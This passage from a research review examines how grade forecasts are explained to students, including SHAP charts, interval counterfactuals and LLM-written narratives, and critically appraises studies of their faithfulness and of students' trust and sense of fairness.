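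In one worked example, an imaginary student called Holly plans to take three engineering courses and one maths course. The engineering grades look similar whether the adviser selects the most or the least promising dots, but the maths grades differ, with no D or F among the most promising dots. The adviser can conclude that maths is the course that needs attention, and Holly can see that the forecast covers a range of outcomes. This pattern comes only from past records, but it is more useful for planning than "maths: −0.09".

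Weagant and colleagues tried the system in mock advising sessions with advisers and undergraduates, and both groups liked it. Advisers learned to read the charts after a short training session and said the system helped them steer students towards their most important courses. The training matters because the people in Budapest had only written instructions. A university that trained its advisers once would still have to train new students every year.

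### Ranges instead of single changes

A counterfactual explanation shows the reader which way a feature should move. Röber and colleagues tested whether it helps to give a range of changes instead of one exact change. For the invented student, a conventional point counterfactual might be "8 quizzes and 4 active days", and an interval counterfactual might be "8 to 10 quizzes and 4 to 6 active days", with every combination inside those ranges producing the desired forecast.

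In the experiment, 236 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online tasks, estimated house prices, a task unrelated to education. The houses came from an artificial dataset modelled on the Dutch market. Each person received the AI's predictions either without an explanation or with SHAP values, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The experiment had three parts.

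1. For 20 houses, participants saw ten features, the predicted price and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own.

In the first part of the experiment, people shown interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than people shown no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The reductions for point counterfactuals (0.12, p = 0.079) and SHAP values (0.10, p = 0.163) were not statistically significant. The three explanations did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment leaves open whether intervals work better than SHAP, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior.

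The first part also probably did not measure understanding of the model, because participants could see the predicted price and reduce their errors by staying close to it. The second part is a better test, because people who understand a model should be able to predict its output. In that part, no explanation helped, and intervals did no better than the others.

In the third part, people who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanation when all ten features were visible, but not when three were hidden. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so using the AI was usually sensible. But the researchers acknowledge that, because they didn't vary the AI's accuracy, the experiment can't show whether the extra reliance was warranted.

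The results may not transfer to students for several reasons. The participants had no personal stake in the houses, while a student may be anxious about a forecast of their own future. The participants could also compare the AI's predictions with the true price after each of the 40 estimates in the first two parts, while a student usually gets one final grade per course. Almost all the participants had a degree. Finally, the counterfactuals described changes that would make a house €50,000 cheaper, so nobody had to use one to plan an improvement.

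Ranges are still worth testing with students because they leave room for choice and don't imply that exactly eight quizzes is special. However, a student may mistake "8 to 10 quizzes" for a margin of error, or for the number of quizzes that guarantees a pass. A test would need to include questions about both misreadings.

### Which of the student's questions get an answer

There is better evidence that students can tell what moved a forecast than that they can answer other questions about it. They can pick out the answer from a simple chart if the labels fit and the colours don't mislead them. Even this may be optimistic, because the Budapest features were mostly exam marks and school grades, which every student knows. The models that Swamy and colleagues explained to teachers used features such as how much a student's time per correct answer varies. A student could see that this feature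 has the longest bar without knowing what it means.

For the same reason, explanations only partly show what data went into the prediction. When a chart prints a student's own values, the student can check them, but only for features they recognize.

One of the easier questions to answer seems to be how uncertain the forecast is. AdVizor displays a range of outcomes, and the BKT experiment suggests that a short text can teach students what an algorithm leaves out. A range and a short text could both be shown alongside the attributions.

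The charts don't show students what they can still change or whether changing it would help. A developer could mark the features a student can still change on any of these charts, but nobody in Budapest saw one marked that way. Showing whether a change would help is harder, and readers make their own assumptions, as the student did who took a bar plot for a list of improvements, and the teachers did with their theories about quizzes. Clearer charts probably won't prevent this, because the people who made these assumptions could read the charts.

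*The explanation dialogues* (2025) offers some indirect evidence on whether explanations could help students dispute a forecast. It reports experts' views on what explanations should offer people under the GDPR, and the experts disagreed about local SHAP charts. Some found them somewhat useful, one found them "too difficult for me", and two thought they might mislead. One expert preferred written text to plots, and a developer could now use a language model to produce that text. Yet some thought a SHAP chart could help customers contest a decision by showing them where to inquire further, even if they don't understand the chart. Similarly, a student who sees "quizzes attempted: 4" but remembers attempting nine could report the error without knowing what a Shapley value is, as long as they know whom to tell.

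## Explanations rewritten by language models

A developer who wants to give students text instead of a chart could show a language model a student's record and ask why the forecast is low. The answer would probably read well, but it might have little to do with how the forecasting model reached its result. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *From Scoring to Explanations*, using models that score teaching quality from classroom transcripts. Deleting the sentences that SHAP marked as important typically changed the score more than deleting those a language model gave as its reasons.

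In the usual design, therefore, an explainer calculates the attributions and the language model puts them into words. For the invented student with a forecast of 52, it might write, "Your forecast is 13 points below the course average, mainly because you have attempted only 4 of the 20 quizzes." This is easier to read than a force plot. However, the language model also selects which attributions to mention, names them and adds advice, and it can make mistakes at each step.

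### From five weeks of clicks to 200 words

Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *illuMinaTE*, built a system of this kind for three online courses, in signal processing, mapping and African cities. iLLuMinaTE works in four steps:

1. A neural network uses 45 features of a student's activity in the first five weeks to predict whether the student will pass. Its balanced accuracy was 91% for signal processing, 80% for African cities and 77% for mapping.
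2. LIME, CEM or MC-LIME picks out the features that matter most to this student's forecast. The system does not use SHAP.
3. A language model receives these results along with the student's own values, definitions of the features, the syllabus and instructions based on a theory of explanation. It writes a report that selects the most important reasons.
4. A second prompt has the language model shorten the report to at most 200 words, in the tone of a professor comforting a student. The text has to state the learning goal, describe how the student is doing and recommend two actions for particular weeks of the course.

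Swamy and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions for the third step. One uses the "abnormal conditions" theory, which holds that people explain an event by its unusual causes. Another uses the contrastive theory, which holds that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. The table compares the two for the same signal processing student, who the model predicted would pass.

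| | Abnormal conditions | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Choose causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control | Ask "Why P rather than Q?" and find the causes that account for the difference |
| Reasons in the text | No problems passed in weeks 4 and 5, weak quiz results in week 5, little work on problem sets | No problems passed in week 5 |
| First recommendation | Study the week 6 topics closely and practise problems and quizzes | Solve more problems in weeks 6 and 7 |

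The first prompt produces a list of recent weaknesses, and the second produces a shorter text focused on one. A student might find the shorter text easier to act on, but it doesn't explain the forecast. For this student, P should be passing and Q should be failing. The language model instead used solving no problems as P and solving some as Q, and gave a lack of problem-solving as the difference between them.

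Both texts consist mostly of shortcomings, which is odd because the student was expected to pass. The prompt may partly explain this. In the example that the paper prints in full, the forecast is a pass, but the prompt describes CEM as finding changes that would turn a fail into a pass. The importance scores in the same prompt have no signs, so they don't show whether a feature helped or hurt the student.

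Three language models from 2024 received the data of a student who had a 99.7% predicted chance of passing and whose number of sessions in week 5 was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 described this number as low, and Gemma 2 added that it was well below average, although the printed prompt doesn't include an average. Llama 3 praised the student for a high number of sessions that week. A student could therefore receive a warning or congratulations for the same behaviour, depending on which language model the university uses.

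### What 114 students preferred

Swamy and colleagues recruited 114 students through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They asked the students to imagine taking the three courses and presented the forecasts as the students' own, but the data came from six other students. For each course, participants twice chose their favourite from a set of four explanations, each with a short text and a graph. They preferred a rewritten explanation to the baseline 89.52% of the time.

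Participants chose a rewritten explanation 89.52% of the time. Each set contained three rewritten explanations and one baseline, so choosing at random would have given 75%. Participants still clearly preferred the rewritten explanations, choosing the average one almost three times as often as the baseline. But the 89.52% figure doesn't mean that a rewritten explanation would win nine out of ten direct comparisons with the baseline.

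The baseline was also a weak comparison. It called the reader "this student", listed features under names such as "StdTimeBetweenSessions" and gave no advice beyond improving the listed behaviours. The rewritten texts addressed the reader as "you", mentioned topics from the syllabus and recommended what to do in the coming weeks. Participants may have liked the tone or the advice and cared little about the attributions. Testing this would have required a friendly text with general study advice for the same weeks but no attributions.

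Participants also rated the explanations for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Contrastive texts averaged 4.18 and the baseline 3.59, with no significant differences among the theories. The choice of theory therefore seems to have mattered much less than the rewriting. The usefulness rating is hard to interpret because participants judged how well each explanation helped them understand the prediction, which the system had told the language model to leave out. Some of the texts mentioned that the student was on track to pass, but none of the printed examples gives a probability, whereas the baseline does. Nobody tested whether participants understood the predictions. The participants' instructions also described the model as more than 90% accurate, which may have raised the ratings for trustworthiness.

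### Gains in a simulation

After choosing an explanation, participants picked one of ten actions for the following week. The most popular were studying more regularly, with 200 choices, and attempting more problems, with 147. Only ten choices were for solving quizzes faster. Swamy and colleagues then simulated the effect of each choice:

1. They took the record of the student the participant had been reading about.
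2. They raised the week 6 features that matched the chosen action by 25 percentiles.
3. A second model, trained on six weeks of data, made a new forecast from the altered record.

Among participants who preferred rewritten explanations, predicted performance rose by an average of 13.5% with LIME, 14.2% with CEM and 20.7% with MC-LIME. The paper presents this as evidence that the explanations can improve student performance.

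The simulation can't support that conclusion because it assumes the effect it would need to demonstrate. It assumes that every participant would carry out the chosen action and that doing so would move a student up by exactly 25 percentiles, so it would show a gain even in the hypothetical course where quizzes teach nothing. The participants didn't study anything, and no real student's grade was involved.

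The differences between explainers are not good evidence either. MC-LIME searches for small changes that reverse a forecast, so it has an advantage in a test that measures how far the forecast moves. All ten actions corresponded to features in the model, so even an action picked at random from the list might have produced a gain. The published results compare explainers and theories with one another but not with random choices. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation used only six students and that firmer conclusions would need a larger study.

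### Better text without better judgement

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a narrative helps a reader use a forecast. The forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity consumption from its consumption in earlier weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote narratives from the SHAP values and also acted as the readers, so no people took part.

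In the experiment closest to a student's situation, the researchers changed the three most influential features and ran the forecasting model again. The judges had to predict whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time with the SHAP values alone and 57.9% when they also had the narrative. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a modest benefit, so narratives may still help with this task.

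The narratives also didn't help the judges estimate the size of a forecast's error. Accuracy was 41.7% with the SHAP values and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% when the judges also had a narrative. In another experiment, some judges received a narrative about the wrong week. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text alone raises confidence. They may be right, but the effect of the wrong narrative narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

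Their most worrying result came when the researchers replaced past consumption with values that made no sense for the season, then asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a narrative but only 15% with one, because the narratives described the distorted figures as if they were normal. Something similar could happen if a software fault left a student's quizzes unrecorded. A language model could write a sympathetic paragraph about falling behind, and the student might be less likely to suspect an error than if they had seen "quizzes attempted: 0".

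Language models are an imperfect substitute for students. They can read a table of SHAP values, so a narrative that repeats the table adds little for them, but a student who can't read the table may learn more from the narrative. Lukassen and colleagues suspect instead that people would be misled more easily than models because fluent writing impresses them. The study also concerned household electricity, which is far less personal than a grade. It is therefore a reason to test narratives on students with tasks that have right answers, but it isn't evidence of how students would do.

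### Asking the explanation a question

Unlike a written explanation, a chatbot can respond to a reader who doesn't understand. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps, with 60 people from outside AI research. Participants saw explanations of the same correct answers from three image-recognition models, then chose which model would be most accurate on new images. Each participant then talked to the researchers' chatbot, talked to the ordinary language model it was based on, or reread the explanations for 15 minutes. Afterwards, they all repeated the task.

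With SHAP explanations, correct choices rose from 48% to 80% among people who used the researchers' chatbot, from 48% to 60% among those who used the ordinary model, and from 44% to 48% among those who reread the material. Each of these groups had only five people, but the improvement with the chatbot was also larger across all four explanation methods in the study. Since the rereading group received no new information, a good FAQ page might have helped as much as a conversation.

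Trust also rose, even where understanding remained poor. With an attribution method called Integrated Gradients, people who had used the chatbot made the right choice 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but their average trust in the explanations rose from 3.85 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had chosen images for which the better models gave more sensible explanations, so preferring explanations that looked sensible helped people choose correctly. A student with a grade forecast can't rely on how sensible an explanation looks, as the teachers who trusted a deliberately wrong one showed.

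Participants asked 358 questions. Almost half were about the explanation they were shown, such as the meaning of the SHAP colours, which had also confused people in Budapest. Another 87 were about basic ideas such as accuracy. A student dashboard could answer many of these questions in advance.

*SCRIBE* (Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot for questions about iLLuMinaTE's feedback. The team first collected questions from 28 postgraduates, then gave the chatbot tools to answer them, including a search of the course textbook, a calculator for the points a student still needs to pass, and a list of feature definitions. The calculator and the definitions are valuable because they give students facts that a list of attributions leaves out.

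Another tool answers questions such as "Would more consistent engagement improve my grade?" It matches the question to a type of behaviour, such as consistency or effort, and bases its answer on CEM's importance scores. It therefore answers a question about cause and effect with information about the forecasting model. The student may not notice this, and a confident answer in a conversation could persuade them more than a bar on a chart.

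Fawzi and colleagues had 108 students each ask three to five questions about each of three reports, using a different language model for each report. The students' ratings for relevance, usefulness and actionability did not differ significantly between a small model trained for the task and two much larger ones. But 47% chose GPT-4o as their overall favourite, and the rest were evenly divided between the other two. A university could therefore run the small model on its own computers, without sending student data to an outside company, and lose little in student satisfaction.

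But students can be satisfied with inaccurate answers. In a separate test with 192 questions, some written by students and others by GPT-4o, a language model judged 83% of the small model's answers correct, meaning that they agreed with the report and the tools' output, not that the advice would work. All the students in the study used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with the report alone, and Fawzi and colleagues did not measure the chatbot's effect on learning.

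### Does the text match the attributions?

A text is faithful if it reports the explainer's results correctly and adds nothing to them. Swamy and colleagues checked the reports from the third step for this with yes-or-no questions. Experts answered the questions for 315 reports, and GPT-4o answered them for all the reports. On a shared sample, GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 95% of the time. For most theories, more than 90% of the reports passed the question about whether the analysis was based on the explainer's results.

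The wording of that question makes the scores look better than they are. For seven of the eight theories, an analysis passed if it was based "largely" on the explainer's results. For the simpler of two contrastive prompts, the text had to be based "only" on them, and the pass rate was between 45% and 65%. That prompt may have been worse, but the stricter criterion could also explain much of the gap. For the final texts that students would read, the questions covered whether the text described the findings, but not whether it did so correctly.

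A stricter method compares individual claims with the explainer's output. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a second language model reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP table and extracts what it claims about each feature. A program then checks these claims against the table. For the invented student, it would check three things about quizzes:

- The value is 4.
- The sign is negative.
- The rank is first.

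*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applied this method to narratives for 100 Portuguese secondary-school students whom a model had flagged as likely to fail. Five language models used the three features with the largest SHAP values to explain why each student would hypothetically have to take remedial classes. The table shows the percentage of claims that were correct.

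| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.9 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.3 | 88.0 | 83.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 93.5 | 72.1 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0 | 71.0 | 57.3 |

The two small models copied most numbers correctly but got the direction of more than a quarter of the effects wrong. Students would find these errors hard to notice, because the values would match their own records and the reasoning would sound sensible. Across all the study's datasets, most errors in direction presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods.

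Errors can arise when the prompt asks for an explanation that the student's data doesn't support. The researchers flagged anyone whose predicted risk of failing was above 10%, so many of these students were doing fairly well. For a third of them, all three top features pointed towards passing. The prompt still asked the models to explain the bad result, and the two Mistral models sometimes invented an explanation. They told students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

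GPT-4o mini also cited causes from outside the forecasting model. The prompt included students' health ratings but stated that the forecasting model had not used them. The narratives still mentioned health for 28% of the students whose health was fair or worse. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, for example by saying that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school". Removing health from the prompt almost eliminated the mentions, so developers should give the language model only the data it needs. This doesn't fix the sign errors, which came from the values of features that the forecasting model did use.

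*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses the same kind of check to correct a text before anyone reads it. One language model extracts the claims, a simple program flags any wrong value, sign or rank, and another language model gives instructions for fixing the errors. The program is important because a language model's general rating of faithfulness may not work. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), such ratings of SHAP and LIME explanations were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.127) to the results of a test that removes the supposedly most important features first and tracks the predictive model's output.

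An explanation can score perfectly on values, signs and ranks and still include a made-up cause. Suppose the hypothetical student reads, "You have attempted 4 quizzes, and this lowered your forecast more than anything else. Quizzes reveal gaps in your knowledge, so doing more will raise your grade." The value, sign and rank are all correct, but the second sentence doesn't come from the SHAP values, and the program can't check it against anything in the table.

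One remedy is to restrict what the language model may write. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) allows interpretive wording only from a small pool of phrases derived from the fitted model. Its example explains the predicted benefit of an advanced maths course for one student. It describes a low socio-economic status as "associated with larger benefits" in the model's general pattern, without explaining why. It also says that an interaction between a "mathematics standardized theta score" of 70.41 and a "school climate scale" of −0.85 "dampens the effect by -0.0156". This wording stays close to the model's results, but a student would need further explanation to understand it.

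## Experiments on trust and fairness

Only three of the experiments on whether explanations make students trust an AI system, or find it fair, used forecasts, and just one of these gave students forecasts of their own grades. In most of the others, a program marked work that students had already finished, and in one it recommended exercises.

### Ratings, clicks and correct decisions

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Some ask a single question, such as whether the student trusts the system's recommendations. Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022), in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, point out that people understand the word "trust" differently. Other researchers therefore ask separately whether the system seems competent, whether it seems to act in the student's interest and whether it seems honest.

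Researchers can also record whether people follow the system, for example by accepting a recommended exercise or changing their answer to match a forecast. This avoids the problem of wording, but someone who follows every forecast also follows the wrong ones. To measure appropriate trust, researchers have to count separately how often people follow right forecasts and how often they follow wrong ones.

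Suppose someone guesses whether each of 40 students will pass, then sees a model's forecasts and may change any answer. The forecasts contradict 20 of the guesses, and ten of those 20 forecasts are right.

| | Switched to a right forecast | Switched to a wrong forecast | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 |
| Forecast with explanation | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 |

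With the explanation, the person switches 14 times instead of 8 but gets no more answers right. Judged by switching alone, trust seems to have increased a lot.

People's ratings of a system are a poor substitute for measuring what they do with it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and others, in which people's opinions of a system didn't predict how well they made decisions with it. Ratings can also understate how much a system helps. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, describe an earlier trial of a program that marks mathematical proofs. Students who used it wrote proofs that scored 11% better, but only about half of them said they were satisfied with it.

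### When the grade matters more than the explanation

The clearest negative result comes from *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation* (2023). Conijn, Kahr and Snijders tested two explanations, which they based on what students said they needed and on published guidelines. One was a full text about how the system scores writing, and the other was a statement of its accuracy. Neither affected students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade itself had a large influence, especially how it differed from the grade students had estimated for themselves.

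The full text was a global explanation, so it couldn't show students why their own essay got a low mark. The result is evidence against general descriptions and accuracy statements, but the experiment didn't test attributions such as SHAP values. The finding about the gap also needs some caution because students supplied one of the two values used to calculate it, so those with a large gap may also differ from the others in confidence or ability.

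Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied students who received peer grades that an algorithm had adjusted. Students whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the algorithm. Among students who got about what they expected, the explanation made no difference. If only disappointed students respond to an explanation, an average over all students can easily miss the effect.

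In Kizilcec's experiment, a medium level of transparency increased students' trust, but the highest level removed that gain. According to The Living Library, a website about research on governance, the medium level was a paragraph explaining the grading process. The highest level added the raw peer scores and showed how the algorithm had adjusted each one. Perhaps the raw scores gave disappointed students something specific to object to. If so, the fuller explanation may have been more useful to them even though it lowered their trust.

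These two experiments concern grades for finished work, but their results suggest what may happen when a student sees a low forecast. Suppose the invented student with a forecast of 52 had expected 70. The SHAP values explain the 13 marks between the forecast and the course average, but the student wants to know why the forecast is 18 marks below the 70 they expected, and the explainer has no data on that expectation. The student will probably trust the forecast less than a classmate who expected 52 and got the same explanation.

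This distrust may be justified, because the activity log may miss some of the student's work. But students who greatly overestimate their progress will also find the forecast surprisingly low, and they most need an accurate warning. A developer could ask students for their own estimate before showing the forecast, then check whether an explanation helps those whose estimate is far from it. The dashboard could also respond to a large gap between the two, for example by asking the student what the data leaves out about their work.

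A different risk is that believing a low forecast could lower a student's grade. In research outside education, Bauer and Gill (2023) found in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that people who learned their algorithmic score shifted their behaviour towards it, even when the score was badly wrong. One reason they give is anchoring, in which people start from the number they are given and don't move far enough away from it. If the same happens with grades, a student wrongly told to expect 52 might aim lower and end up nearer to 52. Nagy and Molontay worried about this self-fulfilling prophecy, and an explanation that makes the wrong forecast more convincing could make it worse.

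But a forecast, unlike a grade, leaves students time to prove it wrong, and some may work harder for that reason. Studies of essay scoring can't show which reaction is more common.

### Why a later study found more trust

*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a conference poster from April 2026, reports a more positive result, also for essay scoring but by a large language model. Disclosing the SHAP mechanism to learners significantly raised the trust they reported. The effect did not depend on their computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could carry out, though trust was highest among learners in the middle of the range for this ability.

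The poster's results don't contradict those of Conijn and colleagues, because the two studies tested different explanations. SHAP shows how much each input contributed to a single score, which a general text or an accuracy figure can't do. Students may find that breakdown more convincing.

SHAP results usually appear as coloured charts, which can raise trust by themselves. Hartmann and Hobert (2023), in *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, tested screen designs for an essay-scoring system with 245 students at a German university. Visual elements made the system easier to understand, and therefore more trustworthy to students, even when the screen gave little information. Adding details about the AI to these visuals could overload students.

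Differences in students' expectations could also lead to different results in the two studies. If an explanation mainly reassures disappointed students, as Kizilcec's results suggest, its average effect will be larger in a group where more students get a worse grade than they expected.

Students' attitudes to AI have probably changed since 2023, but this is a less likely reason. In *Trust, but Verify!* (2022), 260 students at a German university trusted AI essay scoring less than human examiners, and human control of the scoring only partly made up the difference. Orgill and colleagues measured higher trust in 2026 than earlier work had found. But an explanation can't raise trust as much among students who already trust the system, so a later study should find a smaller effect.

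Orgill and colleagues randomly assigned students on an introductory programming course to two groups. All of them explained pieces of code in plain English, and a grader based on GPT-4 marked their answers and gave feedback. The 74 students in the control group were told only that the grader used AI. The other 81 read that it had been developed with real student answers, was about as accurate as human graders and marked answers on their overall meaning instead of keywords. They then took a short quiz on these points. With each exercise, they also saw how accurate the grader had been on that question and how many answers the researchers had tested it on.

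On a scale from −2 to 2, students with this information rated the grader's accuracy 0.90 on average, compared with 0.59 in the control group (p = 0.027). They were no more willing to let it grade them on a test, and they rated its helpfulness only slightly higher (0.85 against 0.66, p = 0.083). The higher accuracy ratings are not surprising, because the researchers had just told these students that the grader was accurate and quizzed them on it. The students may have remembered the statement without becoming more willing to rely on the grader.

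The accuracy figures were also uncertain. The researchers aimed for at least 80% accuracy on at least 20 answers per question, but a grader that gets 16 of 20 answers right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

A rise in subjective trust, as in the SHAP poster, could mean that students were repeating a favourable impression. To test whether their judgement improved, a study would need to show students some deliberately wrong scores and give another group an equally polished explanation that contains no information.

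### A placebo explanation

Ooge and colleagues included a group of this kind in their experiment at KU Leuven, a university in Belgium. It concerned exercise recommendations on a maths website, and the participants were 37 secondary-school students aged 13 to 18. After each of five exercises, the website recommended three more. The students saw one of three screens:

- **Real explanation (12 students):** the website said that the exercise matched the student's level, estimated how many attempts the student would need, and showed a chart of how many attempts similar students had needed.
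- **Placebo explanation (12 students):** the website said that it recommended the exercise because that was what its algorithm had calculated.
- **No explanation (13 students):** the website only recommended the exercise.

The effect on trust depended on the measure. A combined score was significantly higher with the real explanation than with the placebo (p = 0.013) or no explanation (p = 0.014). A single question about trust showed no significant increase over either, and the placebo group's answers were somewhat higher than those of the group with the real explanation.

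Ooge and colleagues reasonably conclude that one question can't capture all aspects of trust, but their combined score is also flawed. It averages students' beliefs about the website, their intention to return and how transparent they found the recommendations. Explaining a recommendation will almost certainly make it seem more transparent, and transparency was hardly related to answers on the single trust question (a correlation of 0.16). Students' beliefs about the website also improved, which is better evidence of a real effect. But the researchers ran many tests on very small groups, so some of the significant results may be due to chance.

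Students' clicks, however, showed that those with no explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those with either the real explanation (p = 0.007) or the placebo (p = 0.039). The placebo therefore seems to have made students more likely to follow a recommendation, although it explained nothing and didn't significantly raise their trust on any measure. Some students noticed that it was uninformative, but others were satisfied, including one who wrote that the algorithm recommended the exercise and "thus I trust the algorithm".

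Without the placebo group, the researchers could easily have concluded that students accepted more recommendations because they understood the reasons. A similar group would be useful in a study of grade forecasts. If students respond the same way to "quizzes attempted: −6" as to "our algorithm calculated this forecast from your data", the attribution has no more effect than the placebo.

### Forecasts of students' own grades

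Researchers at the University of Maribor in Slovenia showed students forecasts of their own grades. *Assessing Perceived Trust and Satisfaction with Multiple Explanation Techniques* (2023) compares eight ways of explaining these forecasts. Fifty-one bachelor's students and 40 master's students took part. The researchers discarded some answers, such as those from students who had filled in a questionnaire within seconds. Bachelor's students saw five of the explanations and master's students saw seven. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 for one question per group.

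| Explanation | Bachelor's students: satisfaction | Master's students: understanding of the model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP force plot | 3.55 | 3.24 |
| SHAP bar plot | 3.84 | 3.70 |
| Text listing what raised and lowered the forecast | 3.46 | 4.13 |
| Accuracy as a percentage | 3.00 | 3.18 |
| Average error in grade points | 3.09 | Not shown |
| Table of right and wrong forecasts | Not shown | 3.34 |
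| Global importance of each feature | Not shown | 4.35 |
| Past grades and forecasts for the whole class | Not shown | 3.74 |

Students preferred the bar plot to the force plot, as most people in the Budapest survey did. The master's students gave their highest rating to a global explanation. The students judged their own understanding, and the researchers didn't test it.

The paper reports the highest trust for the bar plot, but the evidence for a difference is weak. None of the 12 trust questions showed a significant difference among bachelor's students, and only one did among master's students. Each student rated several explanations, but the statistical test treated the ratings as if they came from different people, which may have hidden some differences. The researchers also replaced "system" with "explanation" in the questionnaire, so a student could give the bar plot a high score and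 still doubt the forecast. Every student saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether any explanation raised trust above the level for a forecast alone.

The only significant difference was in ratings of whether an explanation was "underhanded". Master's students rated the accuracy percentage 4.27 out of 7 on this item and the global explanation 2.13. Bachelor's students also gave accuracy information low satisfaction ratings, although students need it to decide how far to rely on a forecast.

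However, being wary of a bare percentage is sensible. The bachelor's model was 89% accurate at predicting who would pass, but 83% of students had passed the year before, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been almost as accurate. The average error of 8.6 grade points is more useful, because a student with a forecast of 55 can see that a fail (below 50) is quite possible. The bachelor's students saw their forecasts only in the fifteenth week of the semester, when they could no longer change much.

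### Fairness and accuracy

Students may object to a forecast because it seems unfair, even if they think it is correct. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, Lünich and Keller (2024) tested what affects perceived fairness in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,047 students in Germany. Each student saw one decision tree that forecast whether students would drop out. The tree was either simple, with two levels of decisions, or complex, with up to five. A line below it gave its accuracy as 95% or 65%. The trees needed no post-hoc explanation, and the forecasts were not about the participants themselves.

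Students rated two kinds of fairness on a scale from 1 to 5. Informational fairness is whether the reasons for a forecast are understandable, comprehensive and coherent. Distributive fairness is whether the result is fair, for example whether the forecast unfairly disadvantages anyone. The simple tree raised both ratings by about a quarter of a point.

Accuracy made no difference to trust or perceived fairness, even though a model with 65% accuracy gets 35 forecasts in 100 wrong, seven times as many as a model with 95% accuracy. The students noticed the figure, because they rated the trees labelled 95% about half a point higher for accuracy. The experiment was large enough to make any benefit to trust or perceived fairness of more than about an eighth of a point unlikely.

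Lünich and Keller suggest that accuracy might matter more to students who face real consequences. A student who loses a place on a course because of a wrong forecast would probably not call the forecast fair. Still, the result is a warning to universities that survey students before introducing a system, because students could rate a short, clear decision tree as fair even if it misjudges a third of students.

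Students who rated their own understanding of the tree one point higher also rated its informational fairness 0.72 points higher and its distributive fairness 0.55 points higher, on average. Lünich and Keller see this as a reason to make explanations easy to understand. But they did not vary understanding directly or test it with questions that have right answers, and students who like the idea of forecasts may rate everything highly.

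Trust in the university may partly take the place of understanding. Among students who trusted their university more, the link between understanding and distributive fairness was weaker, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.054). Students may accept a system they don't understand because they expect the university to use it responsibly. An explanation can't assure them of that, and a university could lose their trust by acting on bad forecasts.

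### Following the wrong forecast

Research outside education has measured whether explanations improve people's decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between two options. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help. Most of this benefit seems to come from the prediction, because people who also had an explanation did only 0.09 standard deviations better than those who saw the prediction alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

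An effect of 0.09 means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the one with the explanation does better about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. The true effect may be smaller, since it was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effects of attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly. The studies measured whether people made correct decisions, not how they studied, so they can't show whether an explanation helps a student plan. Their results make it unlikely that an explanation will greatly improve a student's judgement of whether to believe a forecast.

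Spillner and colleagues show how an explanation can influence people strongly without helping them much. They asked 283 people online, 108 of them students, to predict which Portuguese university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Some got no explanation, while others saw the important data highlighted, a bar chart of each feature's importance or a text with the same information. The AI was right for 11 of the 15 students.

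When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched 43% of the time. The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with text explanations as with no explanation, and about 4.9 times as high with bar charts. Both estimates are very uncertain, with confidence intervals from about 2 to 22 for text and 1.2 to 21 for bar charts. The text and bar chart groups also took part in a later round with a different AI, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

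The table shows how often participants switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Participants | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| No experience with AI, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
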